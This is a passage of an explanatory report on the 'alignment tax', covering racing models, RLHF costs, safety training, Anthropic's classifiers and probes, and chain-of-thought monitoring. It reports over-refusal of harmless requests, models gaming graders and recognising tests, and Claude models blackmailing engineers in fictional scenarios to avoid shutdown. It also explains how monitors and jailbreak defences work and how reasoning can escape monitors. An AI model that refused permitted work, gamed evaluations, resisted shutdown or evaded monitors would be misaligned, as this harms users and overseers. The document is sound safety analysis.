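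Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when a company can develop a new model in secret for some months before deploying it. Secrecy lets the company build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pulling ahead more tempting. Much of their disagreement with Tan is also about how the rival reacts. In Tan's model, the rival is about to deploy regardless of what the company does, so holding back achieves nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's, holding back can lower the risk because the rival notices and has its own reasons to hold back. Their result also requires the companies to believe that the risk is high, since two companies that both think disaster is unlikely will race even if they are wrong.

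### What happens when computing power gets cheaper

Jensen and colleagues study a different pressure, the price of computing power. In their model, several developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner receives a fixed prize unless someone causes a disaster, which harms everyone.

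Performance p and safety s depend on computing power as follows:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive that computing power is. The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety improve with more computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax and a low or negative θ as a small or nonexistent one.

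Their main result for identical developers is that more expensive computing power makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β. When θ is below that threshold, cheaper computing power improves safety.

The reason is that when θ is above the threshold, increasing performance and safety spending in equal proportion makes the system less safe. Let α and β both be 0.5, so that the threshold is 1, and suppose a developer quadruples its spending on both. Performance doubles. If θ = 0, safety doubles as well. But if θ = 2, the more capable system is so much harder to make safe that s falls by half, despite the fourfold increase in safety spending. The developer could avoid this by shifting more of its budget to safety, but competition discourages it from doing so.

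A falling tax per unit of computing power may not make systems safer, because developers may use the savings to build models that are harder to make safe. This is hard to check, since there is much less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because a developer that cannot lose has no need to cut corners. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary by one of the model's creators, explains that a small advantage can instead be especially bad for safety, because developers just behind may trade safety for performance to catch up.

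The model has important limits. Jensen and colleagues could not solve it with algebra, so they checked their claims numerically for a selection of parameter values, and the claims remain unproven for other values. Each developer chooses only once, at the same time as the others, so developers can't watch each other and respond as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Computing power is also the only input, which leaves out researchers and data.

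### An experiment on falling behind

Formal models assume that developers calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people actually behave. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company competing to develop a technology. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

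In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 currency units, but risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. This risk increased with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

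Players did not choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that they would. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then explored the data for other patterns. In their main analysis, the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the other player's previous move. In one version of that analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the other player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This looks like the race described in the argument from competition, in which one company's shortcut leads to another's.

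The evidence on players who fell behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The pattern tended to reverse after players chose Unsafe themselves, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again.

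Because these findings came from exploring the data, they need testing in a new experiment. Every version of the game had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behavior competition caused. The unsafe choice had the higher payoff in every round, which would have tempted players even without a race. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A real AI disaster could hurt everyone, and the experiment did not test whether people take more risks when others share the harm.

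### Shlegeris's critique

In all these accounts, a safety measure's benefit to the developer follows from how much safety it provides. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) that this is often wrong.

Shlegeris calls the usual view the "safety-usefulness tradeoff model" and says he often uses it himself. In this model, a developer is willing or able to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it spends this safety budget on the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. There are then two ways to make AI safer. Researchers can invent techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or somebody can increase the budget. These are close to Christiano's two responses, reducing the tax and getting developers to accept it.

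The model fits what Shlegeris calls a "rushed reasonable developer", which has the same beliefs and values as someone worried about safety but cannot slow down much, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. It needs no persuasion to choose the most efficient measures, so a safeguard that takes less time or money is useful to it. Even capability research can lead it to do more for safety, since a developer with a bigger lead has time to be more careful. Shlegeris thinks this effect is weaker than it sounds because advances leak from one company to another.

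In the other situation, "limited political will", the developer gives the risks a much lower priority, but people who care more about them have some influence over the developer. The model can still work. If valuable employees threaten to leave, for example, the company may agree to safety measures up to a certain total cost and let the employees choose them. Employees who understand the risks will pick the measures that provide the most safety within that limit, and because they work there, they can check that the company keeps its word.

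The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then has a reason to satisfy those people, which is not the same as reducing risk. Suppose a company can spend $50 million on one of two measures. Changing its training process would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, but nobody outside the company could see the change. Obtaining a public certification would lower the chance by only a tenth of a point. A company responding to a regulator who can check only the certificate will choose the certificate, although the training change would reduce the risk ten times as much for the same money.

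Shlegeris describes several ways this happens. A company facing criticism from its own staff will choose whatever calms them at the lowest cost. Outside risk assessors have to justify their conclusions to an audience, so they concentrate on the parts of safety they can explain to it. Lawmakers have to specify measures in advance and choose ones that somebody can verify, while companies lobby to change the wording.

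Gan's work on computing power illustrates the verification problem. A cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. A rule requiring companies to spend a fixed share of their computing power on safety would therefore be easy to understand but hard to enforce.

Shlegeris doubts that governments will solve this problem by regulating the outcome, for example by forbidding any company to create more than a certain chance of an AI takeover each year. Such a limit would give companies a reason to find the cheapest way to meet it. But he expects companies to impose risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed such figures would do something far more drastic than set a limit. If a company did pass an official risk test, he would be more inclined to distrust the assessment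 than to think the limit too lenient.

He recommends judging a measure partly by its political feasibility, meaning how much effort it would take to get companies to adopt it. This depends on the cost to the developer, but also on how easy the demand is to understand, who supports it, and whether outsiders can verify that the company has complied. He also favors techniques that still work when the company using them is not very sincere. He is interested in AI control, which aims to prevent an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to, partly because outsiders can test it more reliably than they can test whether the system is aligned.

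Shlegeris argues for this without measuring it, and he expects both situations to occur. He still thinks that a few people inside AI companies, using cheap techniques, could be an important source of safety, and for them the size of the tax is crucial. In the decision rule, his critique concerns m, the developer's other benefits. Outside pressure can make m large for a visible measure and leave it at zero for an invisible one. Where such pressure is strong, an expensive test with published results could spread through the industry while a cheap internal safeguard does not.

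## Training methods that improve the product and those that do not

RLHF spread without the outside pressure that Shlegeris describes. Customers liked the models trained with it, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it even if they cared little about safety. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, however, often makes it less useful to customers whose requests are harmless.

### How InstructGPT turned the tax negative

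OpenAI hired 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers to about 33,000. The last stage used 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels, because a reward model scored the answers.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Both models have 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

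The computing power needed for an answer grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so on these prompts InstructGPT could use about a hundredth of the inference compute to give an answer that people liked better. If we measure the alignment tax in extra compute, as Leike suggests, it was about −99%.

The tax was positive on some standard benchmarks. RLHF lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and a test of common sense. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by also training on the original pretraining text during RLHF. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still trailed it on translation and reading comprehension. These losses mattered little to most customers, since about 57% of their prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for the classification and question answering that benchmarks usually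 test.

The extra training took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 needed. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second.) *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that such figures leave out the cost of collecting human labels. Leike's guess of 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost is higher partly because it includes labels and researchers' time.

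After more than a year of beta testing, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in its API, the interface through which other companies use its models. It wrote in its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

### Smaller models lose more

The tax also depends on the size of the model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The small models got worse on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well as before when it contained some. Models that Anthropic had already trained on code also got better at programming after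 RLHF, presumably because they became better at following instructions.

Askell, Bai and colleagues had already found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that modest alignment measures did not harm large models. Researchers who can experiment only on small models may therefore overestimate the tax for a frontier developer. But Bai and colleagues used raw pretrained models as their baseline, which makes the tax look lower.

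Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, instead applied RLHF to a model that already followed instructions, the small open model OpenLLaMA-3B. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension steadily declined, while its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

They tried several ways to limit this forgetting, such as stopping the training early or penalizing large changes to the model. Each method preserved more of the old abilities but gave up some of the reward. The best compromise was to average the model's parameters from before and after RLHF. If a parameter was 0.4 before and 0.8 afterward, an equal average would set it to 0.6. Mixing pretraining data into RLHF, which resembles OpenAI's remedy, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data.

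A refined version of the method averages some layers of the network more than others. It raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B-β, a larger open model, from 37.5 to 38.9 and the share of its answers that beat GPT-4's from 8.1% to 9.3%. Lin and colleagues caution that the method reduces the tax but does not eliminate it.

Researchers have also reduced the computation needed to train models on human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which someone still has to supply, but it needs no separate reward model and no new answers from the model during training. *Large Language Models* cites a comparison, judged by GPT-4, in which DPO had a win rate of 61% and the older algorithm 57%.

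### Teaching reasoning models to refuse

Training a model only to refuse can be far more damaging. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues took s1.1-32B, a model that other researchers had trained to reason at length, and trained it on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. Each DirectRefusal example pairs a harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain's examples contain much longer reasoning. They then tested each version of the model on mathematics, science and harmful questions.

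| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. On LIMO, another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science questions by eight points, while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

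The training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so the development tax was very small, but the performance tax was very large. This result is close to a worst case because the researchers trained the models only on harmful questions. A company could mix in ordinary problems to preserve the models' reasoning.

### What happens when researchers reduce the loss

Later work has reduced the loss considerably. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several methods, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

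Sun and colleagues use gradient projection. Training changes a model in many small steps, and before each safety step, this method removes the part that would interfere with general abilities. Suppose a step combines 4 units in a direction that leaves those abilities alone with 3 units, at right angles to it, in a direction that harms them. The full step has a length of 5, so removing the harmful part leaves 80% of it. The protection is approximate and covers only the abilities represented in the researchers' reference data.

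*SAVeR²* (2026) combines a similar projection with rewards for safe reasoning and practice on ordinary problems. On a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average score for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. On a model twice that size, the average for mathematics, coding and knowledge rose slightly.

The method almost eliminated the tax, if the tax means lost reasoning ability. But it also made the smaller model refuse far more harmless requests that looked harmful, raising its refusal rate on them from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the rate to 22.3%, still almost five times the original, and made the model slightly less safe. The safety scores in the main results match those of the version trained without these examples, so the nearly unchanged general scores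 come from a model that refused almost half of the harmless requests that looked harmful.

A developer that tests only in English would probably underestimate the alignment tax. Yoon and colleagues found that, on most models, the tax was higher than in English even for Chinese speakers, whom safety training protected almost as well as English speakers.

### Moving alignment into pretraining

Safety training usually comes after pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the text and included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

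The researchers then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between two actions. The bad action would typically help an AI system deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down. The added documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. On questions from textbooks that the documents had not drawn on, the share fell from 40% to 6%.

The difference persisted after both models went through the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, and the model trained on the documents did so 9% of the time. Adding the documents only in the final tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a company could apply the method to an existing model without retraining it from scratch. The models lost at most 4 percentage points on average across seven capability tests.

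These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer may still behave badly when it can act. But the method is a useful test of what companies will adopt, because it has a small alignment tax and a benefit that few customers would notice. Anthropic lists "Model Spec Midtraining" among its alignment research for 2026, which suggests that at least one frontier developer is studying something similar.

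### Alignment windfalls and the case for a negative tax

An "alignment windfall" is a measure that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to benefit its business within about a year. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is one candidate, because the same tools could detect deception and find ordinary faults. Another is dividing a complex task into small steps that people can check. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, uses this method because its users need answers they can rely on. Companies can pursue only the windfalls they know about, so researchers can influence what companies do by finding more windfalls and publishing the results.

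*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay on LessWrong, proposes looking for techniques that make AI both safer and so much more capable that every competitor has to use them. Its main example is RLHF. The essay argues that the leading companies adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete, and probably not out of concern about human extinction.

The essay also cites OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did four times as well as its predecessor on a difficult test of resisting attempts to get around its safeguards. The essay credits this to rewarding the model for each step of its reasoning. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, reasoning training alone made s1.1-32B far more harmful. Better reasoning may help a model apply safety rules, but it also has to learn them.

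One commenter objected that RLHF combines training for helpfulness with training for harmlessness. The commenter argued that if raters considered only helpfulness, the model would probably become more capable. Helpfulness training would then have a negative tax, while harmlessness training would have a positive one. The essay's defenders replied that RLHF improves both and does much more than stop a model from using rude words. That is true of RLHF as a whole, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company can choose which of the two to reward.

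Another commenter pointed out that alignment research could improve products on average even if a safe superintelligence remained harder to build than a dangerous one. A negative tax on today's chatbots is therefore weak evidence about the tax on much more powerful systems.

A technique that improves the product may also do less for safety than it appears to, because companies have a reason to adopt it whether or not anyone calls it a safety measure. Safety researchers can still make a difference by inventing it sooner, as they arguably did with RLHF. But more useful models also bring in customers and money, which may speed up the race that worried the researchers.

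### What the spread of RLHF proves

The adoption of RLHF is consistent with the claim that the alignment tax determines whether companies adopt safety measures, but it is weak evidence for that claim. It shows that companies adopt profitable improvements, which few people doubted. It cannot show whether they would adopt a safety measure that had no alignment tax but did nothing for customers, or how large a tax they would accept.

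InstructGPT, the first commercially successful version of RLHF, also contained little training against harm. Bai and colleagues note that OpenAI did not include harmlessness training. When a prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. It had become better at following requests, including harmful ones.

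Bai and colleagues collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness and found that the two can conflict. Reward models trained mainly to judge one did much worse than chance at judging the other. An assistant trained only to be helpful was far easier to provoke into harmful answers than one trained on both kinds of data, which was also very helpful. Larger reward models handled the combination better, so the conflict is partly due to limited capability, since a more capable model can learn which requests to refuse.

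Companies went on to train their models to refuse, but this may be weaker evidence against the strong form of the claim than it seems, because refusals can benefit a company even when they annoy some customers. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early "purely helpful" version of GPT-4, found it "totally amoral". It suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress. Selling that version would have invited scandals and lawsuits, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to change it. In the decision rule from the argument about competition, refusal training has a positive cost but also a substantial private benefit.

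Making a model more honest improves the product when it reduces errors that customers can catch, such as invented facts in a summary. InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A company gains less from making a model honest about things customers cannot check. Bai and colleagues did not focus on honesty because they thought methods other than human feedback might teach it better.

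### When good scores do not mean good behavior

RLHF works well only if raters can recognize a good answer. InstructGPT already showed a mild failure of this kind. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty, and the model learned to hedge even on simple questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated an answer that called the question unsettled and offered several theories.

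In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Part of his concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). Models can also recognize a test and adjust their behavior to what they predict the evaluator wants (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026).

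In an interview that month, Christiano said that better grading would help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The three-year timescale is one expert's judgment, but the problem with grading does not depend on it, because any model that learns from scores can learn to exploit scoring mistakes.

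The alignment tax is likely to be lowest for failures that people can see, because fixing them also improves the product. Customers will complain if a coding model deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program, so companies have a reason to prevent this. Nobody complains when a model misleads its graders in a way that neither they nor the customers notice, and correcting the problem may even lower the model's measured performance.

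Much of the usual safety training also addresses a different danger from the one Christiano describes. Tice and colleagues note that the standard data they used after pretraining mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous content, and contained little about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. After this training, the model previously trained on text about well-behaved AI systems became slightly more likely to choose the bad action in their tests.

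Safety training can also fail to carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this problem at Anthropic after models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models directly on similar scenarios improved their scores on the test scenarios but not on separate audits. Training them to give people thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas improved both, and matched the gain on the test scenarios with about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced misbehavior by more than a factor of three, although these texts were unrelated to the test scenarios.

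The training that carried over better also needed less data, which is encouraging. But a company that looked only at the original test could not have told the two kinds of training apart. It would have needed the separate audits to find out that one kind had mostly taught the model to pass that test.

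## What safeguards on a running model cost

Because training can teach a model to pass a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere, developers also put checks around the finished model. One check is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A classifier uses inference compute on every request, can delay the answer, and sometimes blocks a harmless request, which is called over-refusal.

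### How a classifier checks an answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built mainly to keep its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it. Anthropic made both classifiers by retraining language models on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

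After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a cutoff, the system stops the answer. Checking the answer while the model writes it lets the first words appear almost immediately. If the check waited for the complete answer, a user would see nothing for 20 seconds when a model writing 50 tokens a second produced a 1,000-token answer.

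A lower cutoff catches more dangerous answers but increases over-refusal, because it also stops more harmless ones. Since dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will stop more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose that 100 requests in 10 million are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of those but also stops 0.05% of the rest. It will stop 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it stops will be harmless.

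Anthropic designed its prototype to prioritize protection, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the cutoffs and varied the training examples more. With the same constitution, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. They also built classifiers with a narrower constitution that covered only chemical weapons, and these raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemist would have been refused more often than the average user.

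The chemical-weapons classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the inference compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. The prototype's classifiers had been as large as Sonnet itself. The new ones needed less compute partly because they were built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The system blocked more than 95% of a set of synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 14% for Sonnet's safety training alone.

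### What the 2025 and 2026 figures compare

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports much lower figures for the 2026 successor. The new system adds roughly 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, a rate 87% lower than the original system's. But the old and new figures have different baselines.

The 23.7% is a share of the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 1% is a share of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, a more expensive model. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. If checking a hundred answers costs 1 cent, the check adds 10% when generating them costs 10 cents and 2% when generating them costs 50 cents.

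The two refusal figures also measure different things. The 0.38 points are the increase in refusals over the unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's original announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged, counting any that were dangerous, during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

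Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They built their own version of the 2025 design and measured three newer designs against it. They also paid outside testers to look for serious weaknesses, meaning jailbreaks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Compute used by the classifiers (2025 design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
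|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

By this comparison, the classifiers' compute fell by a factor of about 29. Refusals fell by about a third, not 87%, and the last step raised them slightly. Protection seems to have improved too, but the evidence is limited. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found three or four, so luck may explain part of the difference.

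For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, cutting the compute overhead from 23.7% to 1% lowers the cost from $237 million a year to $10 million. Under the decision rule from the argument about competition, a safeguard that saved the developer $50 million a year in expected losses would be worth having only at the lower cost.

### Where the savings came from

In the first change to the 2025 design, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often, but classification used 50% more compute.

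The researchers then stopped giving every conversation the full check. A small classifier, about a third as expensive as the larger one, screened all traffic and passed on roughly 10% of it. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

or less than half the cost of using the larger classifier on everything. Newer underlying models and more efficient software saved more, and the whole system cost less than a fifth as much as the single classifier.

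This arrangement also helps with over-refusal. When the small classifier flags something, it triggers a second check that the user never sees, rather than a refusal. Anthropic can therefore make the first check very sensitive without annoying many people.

The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining extra computation because it had to read everything. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe. For every token, a language model produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations, which it normally uses to choose the next word and then discards. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total is a sign that the exchange is harmful. The researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not set it off.

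Since the guarded model has already calculated the activations, the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With the first check almost free, only the second one matters. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost fell to

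0.055 × 1 = 0.055

which is about an eighth of the 0.43 units that the two classifiers cost together.

The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so using it alone would have caused more over-refusal. But the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone. For exchanges that the probe passes on to the classifier, the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Only about one in 110 of those exchanges ends in a refusal.

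### Wider coverage brings refusals back

These savings did not keep over-refusal low on Anthropic's most capable models. The earlier classifiers screened for a narrow set of requests about weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended the classifiers to cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Anthropic explained that the model was now good enough at biological research and hacking to be dangerous across a much wider range of requests.

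The upper limit that Anthropic gave for the trigger rate, 5% of sessions, can't be compared directly with the earlier rate of 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If a typical session had 20 queries and at most one of them triggered a classifier, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of queries, which is five times the earlier rate rather than a hundred times.

A false alarm on Fable 5 also inconveniences the user less than a refusal would. A weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the system notifies the user of the switch. This "fallback" does little for someone who pays for Fable because the weaker model cannot do the work.

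Security researchers complained within days. cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese news report, collects several of their accounts. One said that Fable balked at helping to read a blog post. Another, Matt Suiche, said that a request to write secure code could trigger the safeguards, even though secure code is just good engineering. He still thought it was better to start too strict and loosen the rules later.

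Much of this over-refusal was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including, as a safety margin, requests that were very likely harmless. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules with expert advice and retrained the biology classifier on new data. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

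Safeguards can trigger more often even as classifiers improve, because the models they guard also become more capable. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. But it is also better at hacking, so the company chose a wider safety margin for it, and its safeguards trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5. This resembles Jensen and colleagues' result on cheaper computing power. The classifier needed less compute, but how often it led to refusals depended mostly on how dangerous the guarded model had become.

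Users cannot object to a safeguard's drawbacks if they do not notice them. Fable 5 launched with a further safeguard, meant to stop it from helping to develop frontier language models, and users could not see when it was operating. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make this safeguard visible, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that false alarms might increase while it refined its classifiers.

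### Do refusals drive customers away?

The success of DALL·E 2's less restricted rivals suggests that refusals can drive customers away, but Leike warns in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that this is only a correlation. Stable Diffusion, for example, was also free to download, which may have drawn users too. A proper test would offer the same customers the same generator at the same price, with and without the restrictions.

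Leike's reason for expecting customers to leave is stronger than the example. Companies that build on a model through an API can easily switch to another, so even a small disadvantage can lose a lot of business over time. Routing services, which send each request to one of several competing models, make switching even easier. Joseph Perla, the founder of one such service, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The same article reports that Anthropic's September update would give some users about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

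That is one founder's impression of his own customers, and it doesn't show how many of them left or what else bothered them. It does suggest that over-refusal is a bigger commercial problem for Anthropic than the classifiers' extra 1% of compute, because customers notice interrupted tasks but don't see the compute. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some sessions stopped midway and that the blocking of biology questions became a running joke.

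### Adoption and the falling price

At least one other frontier developer, OpenAI, uses a similar design. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in 2025 it described a two-stage system for its ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A fast classifier flags content on sensitive subjects such as biology, and a more expensive one examines the flagged content. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, like Anthropic's verification program, gives vetted security professionals fuller use of its models.

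OpenAI had its two-stage system before Anthropic published the 2026 design, and Anthropic was already running its older classifiers, which used more compute, on live traffic. This timing does not fit the idea that classifiers spread because Anthropic reduced the compute they need. However, OpenAI's design saves compute in much the same way, so OpenAI may never have faced an overhead as high as 23.7%. Two companies are also too few to show whether adoption rose as the overhead fell.

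After the method's compute overhead fell, Anthropic used it more widely. By the summer of 2026 it had extended the probe-first design to cybersecurity. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads Claude Opus 5's activations on every request and passes on whatever it flags. Checking every request would have taken far more compute with the 2025 design. But Anthropic attributes the wider coverage to the danger of its newer models, so the lower overhead may have made the expansion easier without causing it.

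Anthropic's use of the older classifiers is also evidence against the strong form of the claim about the alignment tax. The company developed them to meet its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which allows it to release a sufficiently dangerous model only with adequate safeguards. Once it had accepted that policy, the alternative to using the classifiers was not releasing the model, and nearly a quarter more compute was a modest burden compared with being unable to sell it.

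### The monitorability tax

A classifier screens for dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon. It is less suited to catching a model that cheats on a task or deceives its user, because the finished work may look fine. To catch this behavior, developers can monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only the model's actions and answers.

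A model is more monitorable if a monitor can predict more accurately from its reasoning whether it is misbehaving. OpenAI's score for this, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, is

monitorability = share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases cleared

A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it clears none of the good cases.

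To measure the monitorability tax, which is what a developer gives up by choosing a system that is easier to monitor, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. It trained them all further on mathematics, science and coding, then ran each one with various reasoning times. At the same level of ability, the smaller models were generally easier to monitor, probably because a larger model can do more of its reasoning in its activations, where the monitor cannot read it.

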